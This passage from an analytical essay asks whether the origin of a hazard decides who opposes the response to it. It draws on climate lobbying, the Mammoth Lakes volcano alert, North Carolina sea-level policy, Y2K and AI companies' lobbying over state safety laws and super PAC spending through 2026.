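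Another objection is that a forecast can turn out to be right even if the forecaster had no good reason to be sure of it. The models were simple, and the 1982 projections could have been partly lucky. Wide error bars also make the study's main test easier to pass. But Exxon's scientists stated about as much uncertainty as independent researchers did, and never suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. The company's managers had roughly the same information as everyone else who followed the subject closely, which is enough to make its public statements misleading.

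Two of the study's three authors have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns urging investors to sell fossil fuel shares. However, anyone can repeat the comparison, because the documents and temperature records are public.

*INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), which describes an AI tool for searching corporate archives, warns that employees sometimes write memos with a future court case in mind. This is a bigger problem for statements about a company's motives than for temperature forecasts, which scientists can check against what happened.

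### Spending and the chance of a law

In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) estimated how much organisations spent lobbying the federal government about climate change. He searched lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade", and used the share of reports containing them to divide up each sector's spending. The total for 2000 to 2016 was more than $2 billion, or 3.9 percent of all lobbying spending. It peaked at $362 million in 2009.

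He also compared the spending in each two-year Congress with what Congress was doing about climate change.

| Congress | Climate hearings | Climate bills | Lobbying (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | 18 | 64 | 58.1 |
| 2003–2004 | 7 | 80 | 57.7 |
| 2005–2006 | 20 | 100 | 92.5 |
| 2007–2008 | 157 | 124 | 442.8 |
| 2009–2010 | 107 | 248 | 715.5 |
| 2011–2012 | 41 | 114 | 315.3 |
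| 2013–2014 | 53 | 234 | 228.9 |
| 2015–2016 | 51 | 92 | 153.8 |

Companies' spending on climate lobbying rose by about 60 percent in 2009–2010, although there were fewer hearings than in the previous Congress. Democrats now controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress and had promised to pass a climate law. This suggests that companies were responding more to the prospect of a law than to the attention climate change was getting.

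In 2013–2014, members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills as in 2009–2010, but there was less than a third as much lobbying. Republicans controlled the House by then, and President Obama would probably have vetoed any bill that weakened climate policy, so hardly any of the bills had a chance of becoming law.

This supports the view that the threat of regulation drives industry to act. But there are only eight data points, and Brulle calls his analysis of the causes "primarily anecdotal". The figures also cover all kinds of lobbying, most of which had nothing to do with attacking the science.

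Brulle's best-known result is that the fossil fuel, transport and electricity sectors, together with the big business associations, outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1. He did not separate spending for climate policy from spending against it, so the ratio does not measure how far opponents outspent supporters. He cites research showing that utilities with a lot of gas-fired power lobbied for climate legislation because they expected to gain from it.

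Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, tried to separate lobbying for climate action from lobbying against it by companies on the US stock market, in data that now run from 2001 to 2025. Companies don't have to disclose which side they are on, so the researchers looked at political donations by executives and lobbyists. They classed lobbying by mostly Republican donors as anti-climate and lobbying by mostly Democratic donors as pro-climate. Companies that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against action and $195,000 a year for it. Oil and gas companies spent the most against it, about $262 million over the whole period. Utilities were a close second, but they also spent more in favour than any other sector.

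Donations are a crude guide to lobbying positions, since a Republican executive may well lobby for a wind farm subsidy. But Leippold and colleagues' results mostly agreed with outside ratings and with the minority of lobbying reports that reveal a position. If the method is roughly right, corporate money was much more evenly divided than the 10 to 1 ratio suggests.

### Did lobbyists kill the 2009 climate bill?

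The peak in lobbying coincided with the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have cut US emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. Its main tool was cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed the bill in summer 2009. Its supporters in the Senate gave up a year later, a few votes short.

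Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated how much lobbying had reduced the bill's chances of passing. To identify which companies stood to lose from the bill without relying on what the companies said, they compared share prices with the odds in a prediction market on whether it would become law. If a company's shares tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors evidently expected the bill to hurt that company.

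The economists then matched these results with lobbying records. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart among the expected losers and General Electric among the expected winners. The two sides spent similar amounts, but the expected losers' lobbying was more effective.

Meng and Rode then estimated the bill's chances with a game-theoretic model in which companies lobby according to what they stand to gain or lose. They calculated that lobbying by both sides together lowered the probability of the bill becoming law from 55 to 42 percent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Earlier research had valued the climate damage the bill would have prevented at $467 billion. Multiplying that by the 13-point drop gives about $60 billion, which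 they describe as the social cost of the lobbying.

The 13-point estimate depends on the model, and nobody can rerun 2009 without the lobbyists to check it. The data leave out private companies and advocacy groups, although McMahon notes in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that listed companies accounted for about 86 percent of the spending. The economists also can't be sure how much other events mattered, such as the BP oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party, and the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which cost the Democrats the majority they needed to overcome a filibuster. Another was Obama's decision to put health care first, which Meng mentions in *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

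Even if the estimate is exactly right, the bill would have had little better than an even chance without any lobbying. Lobbyists made a difficult vote noticeably harder, but it would be an exaggeration to say they killed the bill.

Brulle cites a study of 98 policy issues that found lobbying money had few consistent effects but existing policy was very hard to change. This probably helps explain why the losers did better in 2009. They wanted to keep existing policy, so they could win by delaying the bill until its supporters ran out of votes or time.

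### Research grew while policy stalled

Industry opposition did little visible damage to climate research as a whole. In 1990, a year after the Global Climate Coalition began, Congress set up a national research programme on global change. Federal agencies later spent billions of dollars on it, and the IPCC completed six rounds of assessment.

Some scientists were attacked personally. In a 1996 Wall Street Journal article, Seitz accused the IPCC of corrupting its own review process, and the attack fell mainly on Ben Santer, who had led the work on a key chapter. But companies that said the science was too uncertain to justify regulation could hardly object to more research. Like the cigarette makers, they could present it as the responsible thing to do in the meantime.

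Climate policy fared much worse. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, partly because opponents argued that it would favour countries such as China, which had no limits to meet. President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001, and the Global Climate Coalition closed the following year. Congress passed none of the major bills to limit carbon emissions that Brulle examined. The large climate law it passed in 2022 mostly offered subsidies for clean energy. Industry certainly tried to delay climate policy, but it is impossible to say how much of the delay it caused, since carbon limits would have been hard to pass anyway.

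### The position in 2026

Climate research in the United States no longer looks so safe. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, which the 1990 law requires. The White House's budget request for 2026 spared planetary defense but proposed eliminating the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which makes its own carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa.

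Congress has so far kept NOAA's research office and most of NASA's science budget, but the White House asked for deep cuts to NASA science again for 2027. Laboratories find it hard to plan or hire when they face closure every spring.

Climate policy has suffered a more definite loss. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" gave the agency its legal basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act. It became much more important when the Waxman-Markey bill failed, because Obama turned to the EPA instead. In February 2026 the EPA repealed both the finding and its limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. States, health organisations and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court.

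When the EPA proposed the repeal in 2025, it questioned the science as well as its own legal powers. That September, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and concluded that the harm to health and welfare was beyond scientific dispute. The EPA based its final decision mainly on the argument that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate greenhouse gases because of climate change, which did not require it to show that the scientists were wrong.

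Government officials made these decisions, and the timing does not prove that oil companies were behind them. Some of the officials' hostility to climate policy is probably the ideological kind that Brulle and Aronczyk describe. In the old industry campaign, the Global Climate Coalition disputed climate scientists' conclusions. The White House has gone further by trying to stop some scientists from collecting the data.

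## Does the origin of a hazard decide who opposes the response?

The simplest explanation for the difference between the asteroid and climate histories is that asteroids have no producers. As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody produces a natural hazard.
2. Only the producers of a hazard oppose the response to it.
3. Therefore, nobody opposes the response to a natural hazard.

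The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is close to true by definition. The second is much less certain, because it fails if people who had no part in creating a hazard ever organise against the response to it.

Even if the second premise were true and only producers opposed responses to hazards, it would not follow that a response to the risks of AI or any other product will meet opposition. Producers might not oppose it, just as members might not vote even when only members can. Predicting opposition because a hazard has producers requires a further premise, that producers generally resist.

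A rival explanation is that people organise against a response when they stand to lose a lot from it, whether or not they made the danger. The two explanations fit asteroids and greenhouse gases equally well, so choosing between them requires other cases.

### Why a few firms can outfight millions of people

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a shared interest isn't enough to make a large group act together. Everyone in a city benefits from clean air, including people who did nothing to get it. One person's contribution makes no noticeable difference in a group that large, so a self-interested member will leave the work to others, even if everybody agrees on what they want. Olson called such a group "latent" because it could act but won't unless somebody forces its members to contribute or offers contributors something extra.

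In a small group, however, one member may gain so much from success that it would be worth paying for the whole effort alone. Olson calls such a group "privileged". Most industries have few enough firms to organise voluntarily. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $10 billion each and spare 340 million people $100 billion in expected harm, or about $294 each. The benefits are twice the costs. Now suppose that lobbying could lower the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. That point is worth:

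- to each firm, $10 billion × 0.01 = $100 million
- to each citizen, $294 × 0.01 ≈ $3

Any one of the firms could spend $50 million on lobbyists to gain that point and still make a large profit, even if the other four paid nothing. A citizen who spent an hour writing to Congress would use time worth more than $3, and one letter would change the odds by far less than a point. Citizens together would lose $1 billion from the change, twice what the firms would gain, but no individual citizen has a financial reason to start a campaign.

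The firms in this example have more at stake, and they would also find it easier to organise because only five executives need to coordinate. The economist Sam Peltzman included both advantages in his model of regulation, which *Agency Clientele Relationships* summarises.

Spending $300 million a year on planetary defense comes to about 88 cents per American. Hardly anyone would organise to save that amount, or to have the government spend that much more. The lack of organised support helps to explain why the asteroid search was short of money for so long.

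Olson thought the business community as a whole was another large, latent group, with little more power than organised labour or the professions on questions that divide the country. The National Association of Manufacturers, for example, got half its money from about 5 percent of its members, and some observers thought its support for a cause was a "kiss of death". Its later offshoot, the Global Climate Coalition, drew on a narrower set of industries with more at stake.

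Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act in 1970, which Olson's theory, taken strictly, would not predict. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, writes that the theory seems to imply that interest group politics will systematically underrepresent the many citizens who want clean air, because the costs fall heavily on a few companies.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, allowed for such cases in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). In *Models of Regulation* (1982), a review of the book, James DeLong explains that Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The table lists the four kinds with more recent examples.

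| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | The asteroid search |
| Few | Few | Interest group politics | Limits on lawsuits against companies |
| Many | Few | Client politics | DART, for the laboratory that managed it |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | The 2009 climate bill |

A *concentrated cost* falls heavily on a few actors, who therefore have reason to organise against it. Wilson used the term "entrepreneurial" for the politics of policies with concentrated costs and thinly spread benefits, because opponents usually defeat such policies unless a politician, official or campaigner rouses the public.

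Wilson also doubted that *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, could explain regulation in general. He thought any single theory of regulatory politics was "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". He thought ideas mattered a good deal, including what an agency's leaders had learned in college. We should therefore be able to use the distribution of costs to predict where opposition will arise, but not who will win.

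### A volcano warning in a ski town

Mammoth Lakes is a ski resort in eastern California, on the edge of a crater left by a huge eruption about 760,000 years ago. Four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 shook the area in May 1980, a week after Mount St. Helens erupted in Washington State. The valley floor began to rise, and new hot springs appeared. On 25 May 1982, after more swarms of small earthquakes, the US Geological Survey (USGS) issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three warning levels. The earthquakes were centred about 3 kilometres from the middle of the town, which sometimes had 30,000 or more visitors, according to the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*.

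No eruption followed, and local people blamed the geologists. Scientists found threatening messages in their cars, and restaurants and hotels put up signs reading "Geologists not welcome", as Todd Balf recounts in *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (Los Angeles Times, 2022). An estate agent told David Hill, who ran the monitoring, to watch what he said because somebody might put a bomb in his car.

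The evidence on the town's losses is mixed. Estate agents claimed that sales had fallen by as much as half, and Balf writes that tourism plummeted. But *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices*, an economic study of the warnings, found no effect on visits, although investment suffered and homeowners believed their houses had lost value. *The Potential Economic Impact of Volcano Alerts* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021), a later study of three volcanic regions, found that alerts did the most harm to house prices and business around Long Valley, which includes Mammoth Lakes, in 1982–83 and 1991–97. Property owners probably had a real grievance, even if the reports of lost tourism were exaggerated.

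Gary Flynn, the town's deputy mayor, told the Los Angeles Times that he and others had lobbied vigorously to change how the USGS released information. "We made phone calls and wrote letters," he said in *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*. In 1984 the agency replaced its three warning levels with two, and that summer it announced that an eruption posed no immediate threat to the area.

The lobbying may not have caused the change. Dallas Peck, the USGS director, acknowledged the critical letters but said they "did not sway us". He argued that the old system, which the USGS had adapted from weather forecasting, worked for hurricanes, which people could see coming, but suited earthquakes and eruptions less well. The valley had also become quieter. But the agency's leaders made the change without consulting the scientists who studied Long Valley. One of them, who asked to remain anonymous,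 pointed out that the change came just when merchants and construction companies were complaining.

The town's sensitivity also affected its safety measures. The state and county built a second road out of Mammoth Lakes so that people could escape if an eruption blocked the first. The road's only marker read "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop". Flynn took credit for the name, saying that signs for an escape route would only make people think about volcanoes. He said sheriff's deputies would direct traffic in an emergency.

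This small local campaign only loosely meets the definition of organised opposition. It still refutes the second premise, because nobody in Mammoth Lakes caused the volcanic hazard. Like oil companies, the merchants expected to lose a lot of money if the public took the danger seriously.

Asteroid surveys have mostly avoided this problem because their findings rarely threaten property prices in any particular town. If astronomers announced that an asteroid had a fair chance of hitting a certain county in fifteen years, estate agents there would object for much the same reasons as those in Mammoth Lakes.

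### Sea level on the North Carolina coast

In 2010 a panel of scientists advised North Carolina's Coastal Resources Commission to prepare for the sea to rise 39 inches (about a metre) by 2100, more than three times the historic rate. NC-20, a group of coastal counties and property developers, opposed the advice. Its president, Tom Thompson, told Good Morning America that the science was flawed and that the commission had ignored the economic consequences of preparing for such a rise. A map showing land under water could endanger permits for many planned developments.

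The group used some of the same methods as the fossil fuel industry. It gave legislators a list of more than 30 scientists who supposedly refuted the panel, but few of them had published peer-reviewed research on sea level or global warming, as Coastal Review, a local news service, reported in *Sea Level Rise Debate Brings Curtain Down* (2012). One legislator said the panel was "making rules based on a fantasy", although the panel had no power to make rules.

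The original bill would have required the commission to project past rates forward in a straight line. According to *The big money behind the assault against sea level rise science* (Facing South, 2012), that would have meant planning for about 8 inches of sea-level rise instead of 39. After worldwide mockery, the state House passed a compromise by 68 votes to 43. The text of the compromise, *An Act To study and modify certain coastal management policies* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2012), does not restrict planners to historical data, although some news reports said it did. The act barred the commission from setting a rate of sea-level rise for regulatory purposes before July 2016, but left counties and towns free to set their own. It also required the scientists to review research on every possibility, including a fall in sea level.

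Global warming is partly an industry-made risk, but NC-20's developers were not the industry that made it, and they were building on land exposed to rising seas. Their interests differed from those of future residents because a developer who sells a beach house in 2015 has little financial stake in where the sea will be in 2100.

The developers were also opposing a rule that did not exist. Robert Emory, who chaired the commission, said it had never intended to adopt a regulatory rate. DeLong notes that the law professor Peter Schuck had raised a similar problem for Wilson's scheme by asking what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. In North Carolina, people organised against the costs they feared. Scientists who study a distant danger may therefore face opposition well before any government proposes to act on their findings.

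North Carolina is a less clean test than Mammoth Lakes because by 2012 the developers could borrow arguments from the fossil fuel industry's campaign against climate science. Without that campaign, they might have found it harder to persuade the legislature.

### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, tests the further premise that producers resist the response to a danger they created. Programmers had saved space by recording years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Companies had made and sold much of the faulty software.

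The Commerce Department estimated that Y2K repairs would cost the United States $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per person (*Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion*, Government Executive, 1999). The federal government paid only about $8 billion of this. Estimates for individual companies kept growing. AT&T's rose from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million (*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, special committee of the US Senate).

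The costs of fixing the Y2K bug were as concentrated as those in many environmental disputes. Yet companies did not form a coalition to deny that the bug existed, or fund scientists to dispute it. Most of them paid to fix it, because a company that ignored the bug would have been the main victim when its own billing or payroll system failed. The deadline was also close, so the managers who paid for the repairs expected to still be in their jobs when it arrived. Many firms did not need an outside expert to convince them, because they had seen the problem themselves. By late 1999 they had already found errors in programs that handled future dates, as the US Department of Commerce noted in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999).

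Opposition depends on the net cost to the payer, which is the cost of the response minus what the payer gains from it. A concentrated cost is therefore not enough to create opposition. An oil company bears a large share of the cost of a carbon limit and receives a tiny share of the benefit, whereas a bank that repaired its own computers in 1999 received much of the benefit itself.

Companies accepted the cost of protecting themselves from the Y2K bug, but they lobbied hard to reduce what they might owe others for harm their failures caused. Mulvin's *Distributing Liability* describes how the US Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology companies campaigned for a law to limit lawsuits over the bug, while trial lawyers and consumer advocates opposed it. President Clinton signed the Y2K Act in July 1999. It gave businesses 90 days to repair a fault before anyone could sue, according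 to *Clinton Signs Bill Limiting Y2K Suits* in the Los Angeles Times.

### Baum's objection

The simple argument takes for granted that natural and human-made hazards are easy to tell apart. Seth Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, thinks that researchers may do better to abandon the distinction. He accepts that people do not produce asteroids or volcanoes. But the hazard is only one part of a risk, and the others are exposure, meaning who is in the way, and vulnerability, meaning how badly they would suffer. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write this as a product:

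Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

If any of the three is zero, there is no risk, so a government can respond by reducing whichever is easiest to change.

Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. The Sun sometimes throws out bursts of charged particles and magnetic energy that can disable power networks and satellites. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and estimates of how often one that size occurs range from once a century to once in 500 years. For most of human history, such a storm would have done almost no harm. Today, some studies estimate that one could cause trillions of dollars in damage. The storm is still a natural event, but it is dangerous now because people have built power grids that it can disable.

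Even an asteroid can do much of its damage through human systems. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space exploded or hit the Earth and prompted some kind of military reaction. He worries that somebody could mistake such an explosion for a nuclear attack. Of the natural hazards he surveys, only exploding stars would be so severe that human activity would make no difference to the outcome.

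Baum writes about the size of risks and how to manage them, but his argument also bears on lobbying. If a government responded to solar storms by ordering electricity companies to protect their grids, a fairly small number of firms would initially bear the cost. They would have a reason to object even though no one causes solar storms.

His distinction between hazard and exposure also fits the earlier cases well. Neither group caused the hazard, but the people of Mammoth Lakes had built a resort next to a volcano, and North Carolina's developers made money by putting houses beside a rising sea. Counting them as producers of the risk might save the second premise, but "producer" would then cover almost anyone who earns a living in a dangerous place, and the premise would mean little more than that people oppose measures that threaten their income.

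### What a producer adds

Cost explains these cases better than origin does, though the cases are few and not randomly chosen, so they cannot show how often responses to natural hazards meet opposition. Origin still helps predict opposition, because government restrictions on a hazard usually concentrate costs on the firms that profit from it. Being the producer also matters in three ways that the size of those costs does not capture.

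A company that produces a hazard earns money from it. Mammoth's merchants earned theirs from ski tourism, and they would have been delighted if the volcano had gone cold. A government could have ended much of the quarrel by compensating them for a few bad seasons. Settling with a coal company is much harder because the product it sells causes the damage. Selling more coal increases both the danger and the money the company has for lobbying.

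A producer that admits its product is dangerous also gives evidence to anyone who later sues, so it has a reason to keep quiet even when acting on the danger would be cheap. Congress saw this problem with the year 2000 bug. In 1998, a year before it limited lawsuits, it passed a separate law to protect companies' statements about their faults and repairs, according to *New Federal Y2K Act Reins in Year 2000 Lawsuits* (FindLaw, 1999).

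Natural hazards have no manufacturer to sue, but the people who study them can still be prosecuted or threatened. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in central Italy in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter. Prosecutors had argued that they failed to warn the public adequately. An appeal court later cleared the scientists, but Balf reports that the case had a chilling effect on others who try to forecast disasters. Volcanologists can also face prison for failing to give a warning, as well as bomb threats when a warning proves unnecessary.

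The third difference is that a producer may know more about its product than anyone outside the company, and can choose which tests to run, which results to publish and when. Historians needed Exxon's internal documents to show how much its managers had known. In the year 2000 case, outsiders could not simply inspect a bank's software and count the faults. By contrast, seismologists at several institutions recorded the earthquakes at Mammoth Lakes, and any observatory can check an asteroid's orbit. Merchants and developers knew nothing about magma or ice sheets that scientists did not, so they could only complain about the experts or find other ones.

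Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk and the collapse of societies, argues that a few powerful groups produce most of the danger. In a BBC article quoted by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he wrote that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power." If he is right, the gravest risks come from the kind of small, wealthy group that Olson expected to organise most easily.

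The claim fits nuclear weapons best, since nine governments own all of them. It fits climate change less well. Fairly few companies and states extract most of the world's coal, oil and gas, but billions of people burn them, and many voters dislike paying more for petrol whether or not an oil company has tried to persuade them. In Mammoth Lakes, the opponents were shopkeepers, builders and estate agents in a town of a few thousand people, so power doesn't explain the opposition there either. Kemp's thesis is about who creates catastrophic risks, and even when a few companies create one, some of the millions of people who buy their products may oppose the response.

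## Do AI companies fight rules on the risk they produce?

AI companies have fought some safety rules, accepted others and occasionally spent money to help pass them. They disagree with each other, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has changed its position more than once. Most of the rules apply to *frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In the United States these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of these companies' models, so companies have mostly fought over state bills and over whether the federal government should override state laws.

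### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes such as an attack with a biological weapon made with an AI model's help. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final version would have required their developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, protect employees who reported dangers and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general ask a court to enforce the law before any harm occurred.

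OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener. It argued that federal agencies have the expertise to manage risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for a small number of specialists. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature" and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

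Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they made many of the changes the company wanted. They dropped a state office that would have issued detailed guidance, and they narrowed the state's power to act before anyone was hurt. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between the original bill and its own version. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain.

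Anthropic had a reasonable argument for these changes. Researchers were still working out which precautions make AI safer, so a detailed rule written in 2024 might have required the wrong ones. But the amendments also weakened the part of the bill that developers had most reason to fear. Musk supported the bill, although he owned an AI company.

The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this is an argument for a broader law, which OpenAI had not asked for. Companies may still have influenced him, as may Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress, or the well-known AI researchers who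 opposed the bill, such as Fei-Fei Li.

### Milder laws in California and New York

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their plans for testing and limiting catastrophic risks. Serious incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers but does not require annual audits, as SB 1047 would have. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the legislature's final vote.

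New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Technology companies then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it, and she proposed replacing almost all of its text with the text of California's law. Legislators resisted, and in December they and Hochul agreed on a compromise.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Terms agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
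| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Release banned | No ban |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

Legislators kept some terms stricter than California's. From January 2027, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the largest must pay for a new state office to oversee them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law in this form.

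In its policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) also backed Illinois's SB 315 and grouped it with the California and New York laws as a common framework that states should adopt. Companies can support a law more easily once its harshest provisions have been removed. Even so, this was a real change of position, because OpenAI had argued two years earlier that states should leave frontier models to the federal government.

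### One rule for the whole country

Under *pre-emption*, a law passed by Congress overrides the laws of individual states. Large technology companies have increasingly lobbied Congress for it, according to policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Anthropic has opposed the attempts to pre-empt state laws. In its agenda, OpenAI supports pre-emption only once a comprehensive federal framework is in place.

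In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026). In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. Republicans were among those who objected. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order can't block states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

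Musk's xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law on the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring, and the Justice Department filed its own suit. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that relies on notices to the public, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors inspect their records and systems every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

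Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, and Trahan began rewriting the pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Companies have a reasonable case for a single standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association, pointed out that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. States may also define an AI product differently. A large company can hire lawyers to deal with these problems, but a small one might have to withdraw from some states, he said in a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith,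 2026).

These arguments apply better to consumer laws than to laws on catastrophic risk. California and New York impose most of their frontier rules only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the rules affect few small businesses. The two states also have different reporting deadlines, but a developer can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. Butler (2025) argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there is no evidence that AI companies can't comply with existing state laws.

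OpenAI's point about expertise is stronger. A state office is unlikely to know much about whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic accepted in 2024 that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle such risks, but it supported state action because it doubted that Congress would act in time. The two companies therefore disagreed less about who should ultimately regulate AI than about what to do in the meantime. A three-year freeze on state laws would matter a great deal if Congress passed weak rules or none. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants companies to publish their safety plans, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

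### Money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, the best-known super PAC on the industry side, supports a single national approach with light regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on US elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future's main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in many AI companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Scripps News reported that the committee and its affiliates had $125 million in funding.

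Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter rules, is partly a response to Leading the Future. Two former congressmen run it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's advocacy arm had raised by the time of Scripps News's report.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections through a super PAC called Fairshake. The strategy is mainly to advertise on whatever voters already care about, even if the ads never mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* gives the example of Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom Leading the Future's ads called a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

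In New York the group campaigned against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It announced the campaign in November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the act. Its advertisements criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration agency. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, donated to Leading the Future.

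Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, although AI groups spent nearly twice as much for him as against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, according to NDTV Profit. The attacks may still have caused his defeat. The primary also affected OpenAI, where Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million after many employees objected.

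The November results looked much better for Leading the Future than for its rival:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85 percent) | 10 (59 percent) |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published these figures, so its total could rise. But we can't tell from the two percentages which group was more effective. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats in the general election. A group could win every race by supporting only candidates who were certain to win anyway. Leading the Future spent roughly $1.1 million per candidate and Public First $3.7 million, which suggests that Public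 First concentrated its money on fewer, harder contests. To compare the groups, we would need to know how each candidate would have done without their support.

Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, so two of the legislators most closely associated with state AI regulation will sit in Congress. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, where it and a closely linked group spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a heavily Republican state. These results don't show that voters chose candidates for their views on AI safety, because Democrats did well across the country and many people were angry about the data centres that companies were building near their homes.

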